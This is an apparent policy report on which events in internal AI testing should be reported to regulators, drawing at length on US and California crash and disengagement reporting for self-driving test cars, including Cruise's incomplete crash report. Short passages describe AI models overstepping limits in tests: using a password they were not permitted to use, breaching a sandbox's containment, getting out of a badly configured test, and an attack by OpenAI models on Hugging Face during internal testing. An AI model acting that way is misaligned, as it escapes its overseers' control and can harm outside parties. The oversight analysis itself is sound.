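# Which Events in Internal AI Testing Must Be Reported to Regulators

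## What an incident reporting duty is and why internal testing is a difficult case

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about a defined kind of event within a set time. Airlines, hospitals and medical device makers have had such duties for decades. Companies that develop the most capable AI models are only now coming under them, through the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Each law has to define which events count, including whether a company must report an event that happens in a test on its own computers, before any customer has used the product. If the law leaves this unclear, people have to guess. Testing is a difficult case for AI models because a model can harm people outside the company while it is still being tested.

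### What the duty is for

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that reducing the risks of advanced AI takes current and reliable information about the systems, and that the organisations that build and deploy them have much of it, including some that nobody else can see. A reporting duty moves some of that information to an authority that can act on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that pooled reports can also reveal a weakness that several companies' systems share. A single company would have no way of knowing that others had the same problem.

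Authorities want to learn from reports so that the same accident does not happen twice, and to hold whoever caused it accountable through corrections or penalties. These goals conflict because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked at reporting in nine US industries and concluded that systems with both goals are rare in practice.

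There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari of US state laws on data breaches, which found that a duty to report breaches to the state's attorney general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred sloppy practice. Data breaches are very different from AI tests, so the figure supports only the general idea.

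### Six parts of a reporting duty

Six features of a duty decide whether a given event ever reaches the authority.

- Who must report. Makers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about malfunctions, while a patient may do so but need not.
- Which event is the trigger, the fact that makes an event reportable. For a hospital it might be a patient's death.
- Which places and stages of development the duty covers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors.
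- What the company must know before the clock starts. One law might start the count when an employee sees the event, another only when the company has concluded that its product was the cause.
- The deadline. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
- Who may read the report. Reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System go to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use them to punish anyone.

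The wording of a reporting trigger strongly affects what companies report. Some of the state laws that Kesari studied exempted breaches of encrypted data, on the theory that a thief could not read it. Companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with car makers, who responded to vague federal requirements by denying that the faults under investigation were related to safety. One of them later recalled its cars for those same faults.

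How much a company must know before it has to report, and how quickly it must then do so, have to be decided together. A short deadline that starts when the company first notices an event produces reports full of guesses, but a deadline that starts only after a finished investigation may not start for months. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest an initial report soon after discovery, which the company can amend as it learns more.

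Other writers divide the subject differently. Bommasani and colleagues name four elements: the events, the information about them, the parties that report, and the parties that receive the information. Wei and Heim list seven dimensions, including the reporter's anonymity and what the authority does after receiving a report. Neither list includes where an event happens or at what stage of development. That omission matters little in most of the industries these writers had in mind, but most of the difficulty with AI concerns place and stage.

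### Harm, near miss, malfunction and precursor

A gas cooker illustrates the difference between a precursor, a malfunction, a near miss and harm. If the rubber hose behind the cooker begins to crack, the cooker still works and no gas escapes, but a leak has become more likely, so the crack is a precursor. If the hose splits and gas leaks into the kitchen, that is a malfunction, because a part has stopped doing its job. It would be a malfunction even if the house were empty and the windows open. If the cook comes in to light the cooker, smells the gas and puts the match away, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the cook has a cold, can't smell the gas and strikes the match, the result is harm.

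The scope of a reporting duty depends on what triggers it. Under a law on household gas hoses, for example, a harm trigger would cover only leaks that burn someone. Adding near misses would also cover leaks that could have burned someone but didn't ignite. If malfunctions were the trigger, every split hose would be reportable, including those in empty houses. Adding precursors would make every cracked hose reportable too, and the authority would receive more reports than it could easily handle.

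Malfunctions and near misses overlap, but an event can be one without being the other. A cook who leaves the gas tap open can fill the kitchen with gas even though the cooker works as its maker intended. Similarly, a model that finds a way out that was left open in a badly configured test has not malfunctioned in any obvious sense, because the people who set up the test made the mistake.

Wei and Heim use a finer scale for the early stages. A hazard is a dangerous condition of the system itself, and it becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. A cracked gas hose in a storeroom is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when someone connects it to the gas in an occupied kitchen. Wei and Heim class both as "issues" and reserve "incident" for near misses and harm. The step from hazard to situation matters for AI testing because connecting a model to a network can be enough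 to cause it.

Near misses far outnumber serious harms, at least in medicine. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, cited by Wei and Heim, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Yet *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy-oriented definitions of an AI incident, including the EU's, are based on harm that has already happened. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public collection open to submissions from anyone, also counts "near harm". Because a reporting duty may not cover near misses, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) checks separately whether a duty exists and whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

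### Models, training runs, evaluations and agents

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. These systems learn patterns from very large amounts of data, and the same model may write software and summarise contracts. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. Capability is hard to measure for legal purposes, so lawmakers tend to rely on the amount of computing used in training as a stand-in. The EU AI Act puts one threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the threshold in a law such as SB 53.

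A model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, the developer's computers repeatedly feed it data and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Early in training, the model does little more than predict the next piece of text. Later, the developer sets it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, scores its attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In these later stages, the model may already be running code and using tools, so training can involve actions as well as changes to the weights.

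An AI agent is a model that can use tools, for example to run programs, open web pages or send messages, and that works through many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its mistakes are therefore actions, unlike a chatbot's mistaken answers, which a person can decline to follow.

In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks to measure what it can do or how it behaves. To measure hacking skill, for example, they may place an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and tell it to break into a mock company network there. Some evaluations try to provoke misconduct, for instance by leaving a password that the model can find but is not permitted to use. If the model uses the password, that is elicited behaviour, and the test has worked. Acting outside the test's technical boundary is a containment breach, whatever the testers were trying to provoke.

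### Internal testing, internal use and release

Internal testing means the training runs and evaluations that a developer or its contractor conducts on a model, apart from its release to customers. Internal use means the developer's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code or doing research. A model is released when customers get access to it, and the period before release can be long. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. Even after the announcement, Anthropic gave the model only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

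These stages overlap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count evaluating models as one of the jobs developers give their own models, so one model may be in internal use because it is testing another. Delaney and colleagues treat the weeks of safety testing before release as a kind of internal deployment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines internal use as use in a developer's own research, development and operations, and one of its examples of the risk is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. This loose usage is harmless in research on risk, but a lawyer reading a statute that mentions "internal use" has to decide whether a test falls under it, and the answer may determine whether anyone must report.

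Rules for self-driving cars apply on public roads, where testing can affect the public. An authority can ask for reports of crashes there, and even of disengagements, the moments when automated driving ends because the system failed or safety required a person to take over. AI models have no such visible boundary between testing and public use. A model may run in the same data centre before and after release, and nobody outside can tell whether the machines are running a test or handling a customer's request. If the test is connected to the internet, deliberately or by mistake, the model can affect other people's computers long before release. A reporting duty that begins at release would miss such an event, but one that covers every failure from the first day of training would produce more reports than the authority could handle, because tests are designed to produce failures.

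Outsiders also have fewer ways to find out about incidents in internal testing. Users of a product on the market notice faults and complain, journalists write about some of them, and public incident databases collect these reports. Reports from people remain useful even where companies monitor automatically. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An internal test has no customers, so the possible witnesses are staff, contractors and the occasional outside victim, who may not know whose model was involved.

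### The California report and its focus on deployment

The best-known advice to lawmakers on AI incident reporting mostly leaves out internal testing. It comes from an expert report on frontier AI that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024 and that Bommasani and colleagues published in June 2025. One of its main chapters covers adverse event reporting, a term from medicine for incident reporting, and presents it as a way to monitor AI after deployment, based on what developers and users observe. The chapter recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also recommends starting with a short, tightly defined list of reportable harms and reviewing it regularly to widen it, because over-inclusive lists in other fields have tended to produce so many reports that the useful ones are hard to find.

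The focus on deployment makes sense because tests before release cannot anticipate everything that millions of users will do, and somebody has to watch what happens afterwards. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on context and may appear only in use. Three of that paper's four authors also worked on the California report, so the two are not independent opinions. Sidhu and colleagues (2026) likewise limit their discussion of monitoring to the period after deployment.

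All of this treats testing as an imperfect safeguard, not as an activity that can itself go wrong and hurt someone. The California report suggests that a developer which does enough testing before release, and publishes a summary, could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting. That exemption is reasonable if all the danger comes after release, but if the tests are dangerous too, the company that runs the most of them could have the least to report.

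The report's definitions are less restrictive than its framing. It describes reportable events as realised harm or other unintended or detrimental outcomes, which does not exclude events during testing. It also recommends more openness about testing before release, but as part of general transparency rather than incident reporting. Risk assessment rules elsewhere also tend to apply only after release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), whose sample includes the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States, found that fewer than one in three risk assessment provisions applies to a model before release.

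## Crash reports and disengagement reports for self-driving test vehicles

Companies test self-driving cars on public streets, so regulators had to decide early which testing events companies must report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, requires reports of crashes. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing in the state, requires crash reports too, and for about a decade it has also collected reports of failures that harmed nobody.

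### The federal duty to report crashes

NHTSA collects crash reports under its Standing General Order, which it first issued in 2021. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers such as Ford and Honda, chip makers such as Nvidia, and small software start-ups, and it does not require individual car owners to report.

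The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human stays fully engaged. Early prototypes of automated driving systems look a lot like driver assistance systems because a safety driver has to watch them constantly. A company could therefore have described its test cars as driver assistance, which has lighter reporting rules, until it launched them. NHTSA prevented this by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the company intends it to become one, whether or not a safety driver is on board.

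Under the order, a crash is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A self-driving car is involved in a crash if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to the impact, even if it touched nothing. For example, it is involved if it brakes for no reason and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist. If the cyclist jumps clear and nothing is hit, the company does not have to report the near miss to NHTSA.

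The automated system must also have been running at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. Test drivers take over when they see trouble coming, but by then the software has often already steered the car into a bad position. A rule that covered only the moment of impact would attribute many of those crashes to the driver who had just taken over. NHTSA also counts a failed attempt to switch the system on during those 30 seconds.

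Serious crashes require a report within five calendar days. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user", or if an air bag inflates. For automated driving systems, a crash is also serious if a vehicle needs towing. The injured person or the inflated air bag can be in any vehicle involved.

A company must report a less serious crash of an automated driving system by the 15th of the following month if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. Below that sum, it must report only if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, the company must file a report if a robotaxi reverses into a parked van and does $300 of damage, but not if the van reverses into the robotaxi and does the same damage. This rule is sensible because regulators would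 probably learn little about the robotaxi's software from the second crash. The monthly reporting requirement doesn't apply to driver assistance systems.

Both tiers apply only on publicly accessible roads, so a crash on a private test track falls outside them.

### When the clock starts, and what happens if a company is late

The deadlines run from the moment a company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines as information from any source inside or outside the company, in any form, including a conversation. The order's examples include news reports, lawsuits and test reports. A test engineer's note about a dented bumper can therefore start the deadlines running, even if nobody has checked the facts. The company may have to report an alleged crash even if it thinks the allegation is wrong.

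First reports are therefore often incomplete, which NHTSA accepts. The company reports what it knows. If it later learns something materially new about a serious crash, such as a worse injury, it sends an update by the middle of the following month. It does not have to look for more information, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data.

The number of reports therefore depends on how closely a company monitors its cars. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The problem is worst for driver assistance systems in privately owned cars. Test fleets usually have good sensors and staff who monitor them, so their owners have less excuse for not knowing about a crash.

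A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. The reporting duty will lapse in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amendment on 24 April 2025, unless the agency renews it.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash, which is where a reader would look for an explanation of what the software did.

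### The 2025 amendment and its critics

The earlier version of the order was stricter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update the report. They had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and if a month passed with no crashes, they had to file a report confirming that.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), written to justify continuing the programme, explains why the agency relaxed these rules. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, but NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also voluntarily contacted the agency immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash. NHTSA now estimates the total burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

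The argument about follow-up is convincing, because there is little point in having someone write a report on Sunday if nobody will read it until Thursday. The argument about voluntary contact is weaker, since a company that contacts the regulator voluntarily can choose what to say. Dropping the monthly confirmation also means that NHTSA can no longer tell whether a company that sends nothing had no crashes or failed to report them.

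In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products, welcomed the government's decision to keep the order rather than abolish it. But it objected that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about companies that underreport.

The order does not seem to have changed since the 2025 amendment. The June 2026 version of NHTSA's guide lists that amendment as the latest, and the agency treats it as current in its request to continue the programme for three more years. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes new work on tyres and on lights for automated vehicles but mentions no change to crash reporting.

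### Events without a crash

The standing federal reporting duty doesn't cover a near miss, a run through a red light or a car that freezes in the middle of a junction unless it leads to an impact. NHTSA can still investigate such events, and says in the order that it will consider information about them, but it must get that information another way.

In July 2026 the agency wrote to developers of driverless cars about what it called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. According to the summary in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the letter said that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. None of these incidents is a crash, but a firefighter who can't get past a robotaxi is likely to complain.

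NHTSA also lacks the data to convert incident counts into rates, because companies do not have to tell it how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. If one company reports forty crashes and another reports ten, the first may still have better software, because its fleet may be ten times as large. NHTSA explains this limitation in its guide and does not adjust the counts.

### California's disengagement reports

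California's old rule required companies to report disengagements so that the state could learn from test failures before they became crashes. The rule, section 227.50 of the motor vehicle regulations in the California Code of Regulations (*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*), defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the company or the car detected a failure of the technology, or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, the second condition was that safety required the technology to be deactivated.

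Neither situation involves harm. If a driver prevents an accident by grabbing the wheel when the car drifts towards a kerb, the company must still report the event.

Companies submitted a report each year by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, whether a driver was in the car, who or what ended the autonomous driving, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could follow. They also reported each car's monthly autonomous mileage on public roads, so California, unlike NHTSA, could calculate rates per mile.

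The duty applied to companies with a permit to test, but not to vehicles in commercial deployment. This was reasonable when almost every self-driving car in California was a test car, but it meant that the reports would cover a smaller share of cars as more entered commercial deployment.

### Why the rates did not compare companies

Because each report included both disengagements and miles driven, journalists ranked companies every year by miles per disengagement, treating the ratio as a measure of safety. The figures that companies filed with the DMV show why this didn't work.

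In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu had 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo, Google's sister company, had 110 in about 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu's lower rate could be due to chance, because six events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate, the usual 95% confidence interval for Baidu's true rate runs from about one per 8,300 miles to one per 49,000. Waymo's rate is well within that range.

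A larger problem was that companies decided for themselves which takeovers counted. Under the regulation, a takeover counted if safety "required" the driver to step in, which is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In its report for 2018, for example, Apple at first counted practically every takeover, and averaged about one disengagement per mile for the year. From July it also counted what it called important disengagements, and found 28 in some 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. Most of the difference between the two rates was presumably due to what Apple counted.

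A company's choice of routes also affected its disengagement rate. Waymo reported about one disengagement per 30,000 miles in 2020 and one per 8,000 in 2021. This almost fourfold increase is more likely to reflect Waymo's large expansion of testing in San Francisco than a decline in its software. A car there meets more cyclists, double-parked vans and confusing junctions in an hour than it would in a day on quiet suburban roads. Waymo therefore ranked lower because it was testing where it had the most to learn.

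The worst feature of the comparison is the incentive it created. If investors and reporters judge a company by its disengagement rate, the company can improve the rate by choosing easy roads or by telling its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. Waiting is dangerous, because a test driver should take over whenever in doubt, and the measure discourages this by making each takeover look like a failure. The incentive exists whether or not any company acted on it. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, argued in *The Disengagement Myth* (2020) that the figures could not show whether a car was ready for commercial service. He had an interest in saying so, but his criticism of the ranking was right.

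There was still good reason to collect the data. Serious crashes are rare, and a company that tests for 50,000 miles may not have one, so a regulator with only crash reports would know almost nothing about that company. Disengagement reports at least made public the causes of failures and the miles driven for every company with a permit. Researchers could also use them for purposes other than ranking. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) used the reports to estimate how fast test drivers take over, and found an average of 0.83 seconds. If a company keeps its criteria and roads the same, a change in its disengagement rate from year to year is also informative.

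The reports were useful, as their defenders say, but the critics are right that companies' rates were not comparable. Most of the problems arose because the definition let each company decide what to count, and readers ignored this.

### A bill to extend the reports, and the governor's veto

In 2024 Matt Haney, a member of the California State Assembly from San Francisco, introduced AB 3061. The bill would have required manufacturers to report collisions, disengagements and other events for cars in commercial service as well as those being tested, which would have closed the gap for deployed vehicles. It would also have made them report traffic violations, which an outsider such as a police officer can observe and which leave the company less room for interpretation.

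The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The DMV was already drafting its own new reporting rules, which replaced the disengagement report.

### What replaced the disengagement report in 2026

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. They replace the annual disengagement report with several narrower reports, which are set out in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules on testing. Which reports a company files depends on whether its permit requires a test driver in the driver's seat (a drivered permit) or not (a driverless permit).

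| Report | Who files it | What goes in it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (227.54) | Holders of either test permit | The full federal crash report, for crashes in California | By the federal deadlines |
| Driving system failures (227.56) | Holders of a drivered permit | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a failure | Monthly |
| Immobilisations (227.58) | Holders of a driverless permit | Cars that get stuck | Monthly |
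| Miles (227.60) | Holders of either test permit | Autonomous miles on public roads | Monthly |
| Hard braking (227.66) | Holders of either test permit | Braking by the automated system above a set force | Monthly |

For collisions, California now uses the federal order in full, including its thresholds. If NHTSA rescinds the order, test permit holders in California must keep reporting as if the June 2025 version still applied. California also requires a report for periods with no collisions, a requirement NHTSA has dropped.

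The nearest successor to the disengagement is the driving system failure, which the regulation calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road, but not choosing a destination. A driving system failure is a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of that work on a sustained basis. The definition includes situations in which the automated system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

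Companies must report each time a test driver took over because of such a failure, regardless of how a simulation predicts the event would have ended. The report gives the time, the cause, and the location to within about ten metres. The DMV can ask for more, including sensor data from the 30 seconds before the event.

The regulation is unclear about whether a company must report a sensor failure if the car pulls over safely by itself before the driver reacts. It first describes reportable events as takeovers by a test driver, which suggests that no report is due, but then adds that companies must report all driving system failures, which would include this one.

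Driverless cars need a different reporting trigger because nobody is there to take over. A driverless car that fails usually stops, and in the immobilisation report the company states how long the car stood there, what the company tried, and who finally moved the car. The company must also say whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle or standing on railway tracks, and whether several of its cars had got stuck within 50 metres of each other. NHTSA wrote to developers about events of this sort in July 2026, and California will now receive reports of them routinely.

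Hard braking has the most mechanical reporting trigger, because no one has to decide whether safety required the braking. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, a company must report any braking by the automated system that slows the car by 3 metres per second or more, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. That deceleration is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw a passenger forward against the seat belt. The rule will cover many harmless events, such as braking for a plastic bag, but a company can't avoid a report by arguing about what might have happened.

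The mileage report supplies the denominator for failure and immobilisation rates. Companies report the autonomous miles of each car every month, separating miles under drivered permits from those under driverless ones. The split matters because only drivered cars generate failure reports and only driverless cars generate immobilisation reports, so a rate based on combined mileage would be misleadingly low for any company with a large fleet of the other kind. The mileage isn't adjusted for difficult streets, so a mile in central San Francisco will count as much as a mile on an empty road.

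All the monthly reports start 120 days after the regulations take effect. Sierra Daily News published the DMV's announcement that some provisions applied immediately. If the 120 days ran from the approval on 28 April, they ended on 26 August 2026. Reports of failures, immobilisations and miles are due around the middle of the following month, so the first full month of data would be September 2026, due on 15 October. It is therefore not yet known whether the new figures will be more comparable than the old ones.

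### Three takeovers under the old and new definitions

The difference between the old definition and the new one is easiest to see in particular cases.

Suppose first that a car's laser scanner fails, a warning appears, and the test driver takes over. This was a disengagement under the old rule because the technology had failed. Under the new rule, it is a driving system failure because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably and the driver took over in response. The only difference is that the DMV receives the report within weeks instead of at the end of the year.

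Suppose a test car is approaching a school as the children come out. The software is slowing down as it should, but the driver takes over in case a football rolls into the road and the software handles it badly. Under the old rule, the company had to decide whether safety had required the takeover, and two honest companies could disagree. The new rule doesn't require a report, because the software did not malfunction. This is an improvement because test drivers should be cautious, and now they can be without making their employer look bad.

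In the third, harder case, the car is waiting to turn left across traffic. Its sensors pick up an oncoming motorcycle, and the software identifies it correctly but predicts that it will slow down. The car starts to turn, the motorcycle keeps coming, and the driver brakes just in time. No part is broken and the software has worked as its engineers built it to, but it has made a bad decision.

The old rule clearly covered a driver stepping in to stop the software from turning in front of a motorcycle, because safe operation required it. The new rule covers this only if a bad decision is a malfunction. A company could argue that it isn't, because "degraded" performance suggests a drop below the normal level, and the software was performing at its normal level, which was not good enough. The DMV could reply that software that turns in front of motorcycles is not driving reliably, whatever its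 engineers intended. It could also point out that the report's list of causes includes software issues and the actions of other road users, which would be strange if only broken parts counted.

The narrow reading fits the word "malfunction" better, but the list of causes makes the wide one quite plausible. Unless the DMV clarifies which reading applies, some companies will report such events and others won't, so their reports will again be hard to compare. The hard-braking report won't reliably capture these events, since it covers braking by the automated system and in this case the human braked.

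Losing these cases would be unfortunate because they are the most informative of the three. Replacing a failed scanner fixes the problem in that car, but every car that runs the same software may make the same wrong prediction about motorcycles. The same difficulty arises when an AI model gets out of a badly configured test without any malfunction.

### Deployed vehicles

Article 3.7, which governs testing, requires holders of test permits to submit the new monthly reports described above. Article 3.8 governs deployed vehicles. Testing can include carrying members of the public in a test car, as long as the company charges no fare and receives no other compensation for the ride.

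The California Public Utilities Commission also regulates robotaxi companies. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV's new rules do not change the commission's requirements. A company's obligations in California therefore depend on which permit a car is operating under.

The federal crash order is simpler. NHTSA requires the same report for an automated vehicle on a public road whether it is a prototype or a robotaxi carrying a paying passenger. A harm trigger is easier to apply across stages of development than a failure trigger, because a crash is harmful at any stage, while companies look for failures during testing and hope not to see them afterwards.

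### Cruise's incomplete report

Even a perfect definition of what must be reported works only if companies tell the truth. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

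The crash was clearly reportable because the car had hit a pedestrian, who was seriously injured, on a public street while its automated system was driving. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff already knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, among other things.

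The omission mattered because the dragging revealed more about the software than the collisions did. A human driver had caused the first collision, and possibly no car could have avoided the second. But a careful human driver would not have set off again with a person under the car. A reader of Cruise's first account would have concluded that the events were mostly outside the automated system's control.

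The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, while Cruise maintained it had shown the department the full video. On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports. It also agreed to pay $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

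California's 2026 rules would help with some of this. The DMV now receives the same crash report as NHTSA, so a company can't easily give the two agencies different accounts. The DMV can also demand more information about any incident and suspend the permit of a company that fails to respond. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, and the officer also sends the DMV a copy if the notice wasn't issued in a traffic stop.

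The data storage rule, though, still doesn't seem to cover what happened in the Cruise crash. Test permit holders must certify that their cars store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and must keep that data for three years. The department can ask for more, but the required recording may end at impact, and Cruise's car dragged the woman after that.

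## Testing on private tracks, in other states and in simulation

Most testing of self-driving software happens where neither California nor the federal government requires a report. Waymo reported to the DMV that it drove 635,868 autonomous miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2016. Its software also drove about 2.5 billion miles in simulation in 2016, according to a 2017 article by Alexis Madrigal in *The Atlantic*. That is almost 4,000 times the reported mileage. Waymo also had a private test site on a former air force base in California's Central Valley, and test cars in other states.

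The table shows where the routine duties apply. It assumes a crash serious enough for a federal report, and a driving system malfunction that made the test driver take over.

| Where it happens | Crash: report to NHTSA | Crash: report to California DMV | Driving system failure: report to California DMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public road in California | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closed track | No | No | No |
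| Public road in another US state | Yes | Only if a truck developer wants credit for the miles | Only if a truck developer wants credit for the miles |
| Simulation | No | No | No |

### What counts as a public road

The California DMV defines a public road as a "highway", "street" or "offstreet public parking facility", using the meanings in the state's Vehicle Code. Highways and streets are places that a public body maintains and the public may drive on. The parking facilities are publicly owned car parks and free private ones that are open to shoppers. A test car that loses track of a pedestrian in a supermarket's free car park is therefore on a public road, but a test car in a private garage that charges for parking is not.

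The federal order applies on any "publicly accessible road", which NHTSA does not define in the order. Since the wording depends on who can use a road, not who maintains it, it probably covers a privately maintained road through a housing estate that anyone can drive down. That road would not be a highway or street in California. The difference matters little for crashes, because California copies the federal order on crash reporting, but it could determine whether a company has to report a driving system failure.

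A fenced test track is outside both definitions. If a car on a track fails to recognise a child-sized dummy and knocks it over, the company has no crash to report to NHTSA, and so none to report to California either.

The rule is less clear for driving system failures, because section 227.56, which requires reports of them, does not mention public roads. The sections on hard braking and mileage do, so a lawyer could argue that the omission was deliberate and that failures on a track count. The rest of the regulation makes this hard to believe. Its stated purpose is to regulate vehicles on public roads, it defines the driving task as what a vehicle needs to do "in on-road traffic", and it defines "testing" as operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads, which excludes driving on a private track.

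There is a good case for exempting track tests from reporting. Engineers use tracks to make cars fail, for instance by pushing a dummy out from behind a parked van to find the speed at which the car can no longer stop in time. Publishing a count of those failures would mainly reward companies for setting easier tests. Tracks are also fenced off, so the tests endanger only the people working there, and employers must already report serious injuries to the workplace safety authority.

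Leaving out track tests is a weakness because the same software can also run on public roads. If the car that hit the dummy runs the same version as fifty cars in San Francisco, the company has learned something about the risk to real children there, but regulators won't learn it from an incident report. The California DMV can demand information about incidents, but it defines both kinds of demand in terms of vehicles on public roads, so it would have trouble using them to ask about the dummy.

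### Uber's move to Arizona

California's crash reports cover only crashes within the state, though public roads in Arizona are no safer. Before NHTSA issued its order in 2021, no federal rule required companies to report crashes elsewhere, so what a regulator learned about a test car depended heavily on where the company chose to drive it.

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel. It had not applied for a testing permit, which cost $150 and would have required it to report crashes and disengagements. Uber argued that it did not need a permit because California defined autonomous technology as technology that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars could not yet do that.

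The argument had some support in the wording, but it would have exempted almost every test car in the state, since companies put a driver in a test car because the software still needs watching. The DMV rejected it and on 21 December revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. The next day Uber put them on trucks to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had publicly invited the company.

California later changed its definition of a test vehicle. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2018 rules describes a test vehicle as one that performs the driving task but requires a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously. Under the 2026 rules, whether a car is a test vehicle does not depend on whether a person is monitoring it. A company can no longer avoid reporting on the grounds that its software is unfinished.

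Arizona neither required a permit for testing with a driver on board nor collected disengagement reports. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who should have braked, was looking at her phone.

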